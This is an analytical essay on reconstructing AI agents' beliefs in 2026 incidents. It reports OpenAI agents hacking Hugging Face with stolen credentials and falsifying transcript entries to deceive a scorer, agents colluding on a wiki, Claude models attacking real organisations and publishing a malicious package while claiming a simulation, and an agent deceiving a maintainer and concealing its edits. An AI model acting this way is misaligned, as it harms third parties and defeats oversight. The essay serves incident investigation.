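The investigators wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, which is suitably cautious. The agents' ability to calculate their flags supports this claim better than the 60% figure, which depends on one AI reader's ranking of mixed motives. The sample also covers a single hour when the attack was already succeeding, so it doesn't show why agents had begun looking for credentials two days earlier. That search seems to have started when the board's founder found a locked dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test.

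Hugging Face's conclusion was reasonable given the evidence it had. It could not read the agents' reasoning, and an agent would have tried to download private datasets whether it was looking for solutions or for clues about the scorer.

### Beliefs the investigators could not explain

Some agents thought Hugging Face's systems might be running the ExploitGym targets. If so, breaking in could let them swap an impossible target for an easier one. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why the agents thought this or whether they had good reason to.

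The belief may have been weak. PHASEONE[big] (the investigators replaced part of its handle) was an agent that had organised much of the earlier work on deceiving the scorer. It asked other agents to look for a connection, but wrote in the same message that Hugging Face was "likely" separate. A small chance of a large benefit was apparently enough to justify the search. The other agents found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] then seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

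The investigators were also puzzled that agents worried much more about the scorer reading their actions than about it reading their reasoning. One agent asked, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to manipulate its reasoning to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues guess that the model may have learned that scorers ignore reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, or that the agents may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of scorers.

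The belief is in the weights under the first guess and in the context under the second. With access to the research model, an investigator could have run fresh instances with and without the paper to see which guess was right. Either way, the agents' lack of concern makes their reasoning somewhat better evidence, because they had less motive to write it for an audience. Their reasoning could still have left out things that influenced them.

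Some messages remained unclear even after the investigators had learned much of the agents' shorthand. The investigators chose not to paraphrase one piece of reasoning because they were too unsure of what it meant.

### Reconstructing the timestamps

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. The steps within a transcript were nearly always in order, so an investigator could usually tell what an agent had read before it acted. The missing times made it harder to compare agents, such as learning which of two had discovered something first. This is a milder problem than the lost message order in the logical examples, where the agent's own beliefs depended on the missing information.

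Agents sometimes saw the real time in the result of a command or a web request. Wijk and colleagues used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw time $t_a$ at step $a$ and $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is

$$t_k=t_a+\frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160. The estimate for step 120 is 10:10. But if one command between steps 100 and 120 took 20 minutes and the other steps all took the same time, the true time was about 10:23.

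To measure such errors, the investigators hid each known time in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so most trials tested the parts of the transcripts where times are easiest to estimate.

The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their estimates were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten whose times were interpolated. They expect small errors in most places, but possibly errors of hours where known times are sparse or near the beginning or end of a transcript.

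This is accurate enough to place the stages of the attack, but too coarse for some questions about what agents knew of one another's plans. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, so an error of a few minutes could make an objection written in time look late. When one transcript seemed to show tampering from before the board existed, the investigators concluded that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the event wasn't tampering.

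### Estimating what was missing

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each to the run that wrote it. They could trace three of the 15 messages that concerned the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI searched again and found six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity. The investigators had therefore worked without most of the relevant transcripts during their first two visits.

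OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI reader found the exact action behind 93. The investigators believe that it found the right agent, though not the action, for six more. (The rows in their table of results add up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.)

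Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity. The first figure is slightly overstated, since 99 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 95%. The test also starts from messages that survived on the board, so it can't reveal messages that an agent deleted. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, after agents had gained access that would have made deletion feasible. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to delete messages but no successes. They think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

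Much of the missing activity disappeared when the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked, reset themselves. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but left its messages on the board. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3 to 4% of agents' activity after finding the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a gap, both from the same agent, which later noticed messages it did not remember sending.

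This makes it less difficult to reconstruct the agent's beliefs than an ordinary gap would, because the agent also lost the text missing from the transcript. The surviving text still shows what information it had afterwards. The messages on the board show what it had told the others before the reset, but the reasoning behind them is gone. Some transcripts also stop too early, and in those cases the agent may have carried on with text that nobody can now read. This is one reason Wijk and colleagues know little about what the agents finally submitted.

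### Falsified entries

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents falsified. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read the transcripts, and were practising ways to deceive it. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, often because the agent's reasoning described the test.

The investigators learned of this only on their third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed it, and the later search that found the 96 also missed some, including one by the board's founder, so they expect the true number to be somewhat higher. They also looked for agents that had changed earlier entries in their transcripts, and found many that had tried but none that had succeeded.

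A thorough falsification might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would probably not have gone straight from crude tests to perfect forgery, so a search should have found some cases in between. This is plausible, though the argument is a little weaker because the readers are known to have missed cases.

The falsified calls do limited damage to a reconstruction of the agents' beliefs, because they did not let an agent see any output that was missing from its transcript. The transcript is therefore still a good record of what the agent read. It is unreliable mainly about which commands actually ran, which would usually matter more to investigators of an ordinary security breach.

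### Errors of the AI readers

Three people couldn't read a thousand transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could check only in part. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, told The New York Times that the AIs were "a little bit sloppy".

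More seriously, the AI readers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading. Hjalmar Wijk told the Times that the readers' analysis was "very credulous". In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The first reader didn't clearly explain that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the code's owner might have approved it too.

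This bias affects the conclusions unequally. Readers that accept agents' excuses should be less likely to report that the agents knew they were doing wrong, so the finding that many recognised the attack as out of scope is more credible. The readers found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people, but the bias makes this finding less reassuring. It could also have led readers to accept whatever motive an agent gave last.

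GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. An analysis by an unrelated model would have been a useful check.

### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody could replay a transcript through it, resample its decisions, or test whether fresh instances would stop trying to alter their transcripts if told that no scorer would read them. The conclusions about the agents' beliefs rest on what the agents wrote and did.

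OpenAI also set the period, from June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the published version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the passages where they were unsure what the agent had meant. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions the report points out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

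The chosen period leaves out earlier events that may have shaped what the agents believed from the start. According to OpenAI, agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May, and on May 13 one of them searched Hugging Face because it thought its test might have come from there. The research model trained during the weeks when agents had this unintended message board and internet access. That training could have made its instances more likely to look for other agents, or to think of Hugging Face, before they read their tasks. This is possible even though they reacted to the new board in July with excitement, as if they had not expected one. The July transcripts alone are not enough to distinguish these initial tendencies from what the agents learned during the test.

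The investigators also had no transcripts from the days after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. In the New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said this was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

### The companies' own reconstructions

Hugging Face worked without the transcripts. Its engineers recovered about 17,600 actions, mainly from logs in an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, reproduces daily counts in which 7,677 of these actions, or 44%, took place on July 11. The message board was also busiest that day. The two records are largely independent, so their agreement is some evidence that the reconstructed times are right at least to the day.

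Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", but Wijk and colleagues count about 700 agents. From outside, many agents sharing one base and one set of stolen credentials could easily look like a single intruder. This mistake affects Hugging Face's descriptions of what "the agent" inferred and wanted, which combine the beliefs of hundreds of instances. Some instances had doubts that others did not, and at least one refused to take part.

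OpenAI's report agrees with Wijk and colleagues on the main sequence of events and on the research model's leading role. Its account of motive is closer to Hugging Face's. It states that agents inferred Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks, and it calls their actions a by-product of trying to solve the tests. The transcripts, however, suggest that many agents had given up on solving their tasks and were trying to pass without a solution.

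The two reports also differ on how many Hugging Face credentials an agent found on July 10. OpenAI states that it found 14, while Wijk and colleagues write that it found two working ones. In its reasoning, the agent mentions "multiple accounts", which fits either number. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on August 26, and checking its claims was outside their agreed scope.

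## Investigations with only part of the record

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning but couldn't run the main model. Among other investigators in 2026, some outsiders had only the public web pages that agents had edited, while Anthropic had complete transcripts of its own incidents and could restart its models partway through them.

### Public posts without reasoning

In May 2026, AI agents began posting on a German-language wiki for software developers, which had received 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers have collected about 18,000 of the agents' posts, most from that wiki, on the site collusion.wiki.

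The researchers inferred the agents' task from what the agents asked one another. Each agent apparently had to answer about five questions by searching the web. One had almost 16 minutes for its first question. Agents then had a break (43 minutes in one case) before getting a question they hadn't seen, with as little as 65 seconds to answer it. Many received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that learned its next question early could look up the answer during the break. The agents used their posts to ask for upcoming questions and to pool answers, which is good evidence that they wanted to do well on the task.

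It is less clear what the agents believed about the rules. The researchers think the agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They call the agents' cooperation collusion, which they define as gaining an advantage in a way the developers did not intend. That definition applies whether or not the agents knew what the developers intended.

It is easier to establish that some agents expected pages late in the alphabet to survive longer. Willison recounts that on June 19, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup pages with names that began with ZZZ. One of them also posted a warning about the deletions. The backups and the warning both support this belief, but they don't establish whether the agents thought a person was objecting to their posts. The warning mentioned a "cleanup/deletion sweep", which could just as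 well be an automatic process.

The wiki stores every edit of more than 64 characters, and the researchers used this history to rebuild all but a few of the deleted pages. The dates in the agents' names, such as "OpenAIJul3Watcher", are a poor guide to when they posted, because each agent had apparently received a different, randomly chosen current date.

The researchers didn't rely on names alone to identify the operator, since an agent can call itself anything. They found that 98.5% of the wiki edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Within minutes of an edit, the page usually received a visit from an address used by ChatGPT's web-reading tool. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on this wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

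The researchers don't know whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They describe their account as a best guess and think the agents' chain of thought would probably reveal much more about motive and strategy.

Reuters reports that other investigators looked for more sites, often by searching for text that matched strings on the German wiki. This is a good way to find more traces of the same agents, but it misses agents that left different text. Axios describes a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Much of this activity was not independently confirmed, and the volunteers could not tell who ran the agents on most of the new sites.

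Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a case from October 2026 in which both the model and its operator are unknown. Two automated workflows used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, trying to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions for AI models. One of them split its code across 42 web addresses. It may have believed that it wasn't allowed to run code and tried to get around the ban, or it may only have found that the program was too long for one address. An investigator who had the model could give copies the same question with and without a ban on running code, but outsiders can't do this because they don't know which model it was.

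### Real targets that looked like part of an exercise

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three such incidents in 141,006 runs. In each, the prompt said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic wrote that Claude had acted on the false belief that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

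In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had questioned copies of the models at many points in the transcripts, resampled edited versions of them, and examined the models' activations. It had also found a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | What it did | What it appears to have believed |
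|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and changed user records | The company was real and part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Lost its target and broke into neighbouring systems | The systems were simulated, until it recognised a real company near the end |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, which 15 outside systems installed | It wrote that everything was simulated, but Anthropic doubts that this was fully sincere |
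| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target and broke into another party's machine | The machine was part of the exercise |

For Opus 4.7, the belief that mattered was about permission. When Anthropic asked copies of the model about the company, 89% of answers said it was real and 75% said the copies had authorisation. In resampled runs, adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed how often copies acted against the company (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and an operator's note reduced it to zero.

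The internal research model provides the best evidence of a sincere mistake. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this part, copies of the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. The original model later recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. No copies stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one, but all of them stopped when Anthropic began their reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it thought the target was real, although Anthropic also found that the model had been too ready to see evidence of a simulation.

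In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because this model had decided to stop. But when Anthropic resampled from the same point, only 5.5% of copies stopped within ten actions. If every further ten actions gave each copy an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half would stop within about 120 actions, but if some copies consistently tended to continue, they might do so indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

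The early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the attacks as aimed at the exercise's own machines. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the other three.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

Mythos 5 is the hardest case. In its reasoning, it repeatedly called the internet a simulation, even while searching for a phone number to register an email address. To check whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each tool result to separate instances without the rest of the transcript. Those instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, while the model's reasoning in the original run had clearly labelled only about 1% as real.

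Anthropic attributes this gap to bias, but part of it may arise simply because the separate instances had not seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access. A model that trusted the prompt would reasonably expect a good simulation to look real. Anthropic also asked the separate instances to judge each result, while the 1% figure includes only what the original model happened to write.

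The resampling results are stronger evidence. Anthropic edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, to make the systems look more clearly real. The share of copies writing that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet copies took actions outside the sandbox about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. A copy that writes "might be real" may still think this very unlikely. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, no copy uploaded the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do it. The model seems to have needed to be nearly certain that the target was real before it would stop.

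One copy estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. By the earlier formula for weighing harm against benefit, going ahead at 5% makes sense only if the agent considers the harm of attacking a real system less than 19 times as great as the benefit of attacking a simulated one. When the investigators asked why it was continuing, the copy lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% without any new evidence. At 1%, going ahead makes sense even if the agent considers the harm up to 99 times as great.

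The answers also changed during the run, so there may be no single answer that holds for all of it. Soon after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package was published. After the software compressed the context a second time, the share rose to about 40%.

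Copies of the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise that operators would not read the answers, and in 13% without that promise. The activations gave weaker evidence of hidden doubt. A tool that describes activations in words indicated "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, but such tools can invent explanations.

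Anthropic was right to stop taking the model's reasoning at face value. But a model that considered a simulation likely and avoided examining the alternative seems to fit Anthropic's evidence at least as well as one that knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### An incident with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a related incident in its own tests, but could not determine what the agents had believed. *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

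Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain why an agent might have mistaken a real website for a fictional one. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

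This concealment suggests the agent expected an honest account to hurt its chances. It doesn't show that the agent thought the maintainer was a real person, because an agent might also deceive a maintainer it thought was fictional. AISI writes that it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood its actions were real, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, refers to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open what the agents themselves believed.

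AISI says more definitely that, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. It adds that the prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the necessary instructions. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent and a mistaken belief could have spread between them.

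### What a missing entry shows

Investigators can weigh a missing log entry in the same way as a warning that a model's reasoning never mentions. Suppose the update agent's log has no entry showing that it opened a failed test report. Let $p$ be the probability that it opened the report, as estimated before searching the log, and let $d$ be the chance that the investigator would find an entry if it had. If the log never contains false entries, finding none changes the probability to

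$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

A missing entry is therefore evidence against an event only to the extent that the event would have left an entry the investigator could find. If $p$ is 20% and the software records 99% of the files the agent opens, the probability falls to about 0.2%. If the software loses half of these entries, it falls only to 11%. If the software doesn't record opened files at all, it stays at 20%.

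An event can go unnoticed because it left no trace, the software discarded the trace, the search didn't cover it, or the reader overlooked it. Anthropic's first search had incomplete coverage because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs, which included the fourth incident, in August while preparing transcripts for METR.

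Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 30% chance of another incident. If the search covers every relevant transcript and catches 90% of incidents, finding nothing lowers the chance to 4%. If it covers only 80% of the transcripts, the chance falls only to 11%.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but with only four known incidents to test the search on, the detection rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like, and other incidents may have been harder to recognise.

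A missing log entry is even weaker evidence that an agent didn't do something if the agent could have erased the entry. Suppose a log would normally show an act 90% of the time, but an agent that had done it would erase the entry half the time. Then $d$, the chance that the log shows the act if it happened, is 45%, and finding no entry lowers a 20% suspicion to 12%, rather than the 2% it would reach without erasure.

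For beliefs, $d$ is often low, because an agent may never write down what it takes for granted. Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of resampled runs, but when Anthropic asked it about authorisation directly, a quarter of its answers were "unsure". Either the question created the doubt, or the model already had it and rarely wrote about it. If no agent on the German wiki ever mentioned a ban on writing to websites, that would be weak evidence that they didn't know of one, since they had little reason to discuss it.

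### What investigators need

The right remedy can depend on what the model believed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. A filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that was deliberately evading oversight will find a way around the filter.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a similar uncertainty about EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The assistant may have mistaken the instructions for its user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The public reports don't contain enough information to tell which, so the paper calls for the full text the assistant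 received, its reasoning, and documentation of its defences.

They recommend that developers keep records of all inputs and outputs of both the model and the surrounding software. The table also shows how the main items would help reconstruct a belief.

| What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning | What the model had read, and how it interpreted it |
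| Timestamps and session identifiers | Which instance received a message, and when |
| Exact model version and sampling settings | Which model to question or replay |
| Tool results, errors and the tool's state | Whether the model overlooked a fact or never received it |
| Access to the same model and software | Whether removing a piece of evidence changes what copies do |

METR's July 2026 proposal goes further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It would let independent researchers run every model involved, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower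 early reports to establish the basic facts.

Keeping and sharing all this is risky because agents' logs contain private messages, passwords and browsing histories, and each extra month of storage adds to what thieves could steal. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept ordinary inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some customers had agreements under which the company stored nothing. They propose keeping complete logs for a limited period, and extending that period if an incident needs investigation or if the agent does risky work such as spending users' money.

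Companies also have trade secrets in their system prompts, software and weights. Ezell and colleagues suggest that outside investigators work on the company's premises or through restricted connections. They recommend redacting sensitive details from published reports. Investigators still need the originals to rerun a model, because even a small redaction can change its behavior. In Anthropic's experiment, replacing one real company name with an invented one stopped copies of the research model from ever backing off.

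Outsiders also depend on companies to tell them that an incident happened. OpenAI said in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that the field has no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour, and that the company was developing a framework.

### What the EU will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

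An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

A log that meets these requirements could easily contain too little to reconstruct a belief. Article 12 does not explicitly require keeping the full text of the context window, the chain of thought or a copy of the weights. If the update agent fell under the Act, its log might record that it installed a release and that an error followed, but not the test report it had read beforehand.

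Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, and the company found the transcripts in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had them, though the Act's high-risk rules might not cover an internal test like this one.
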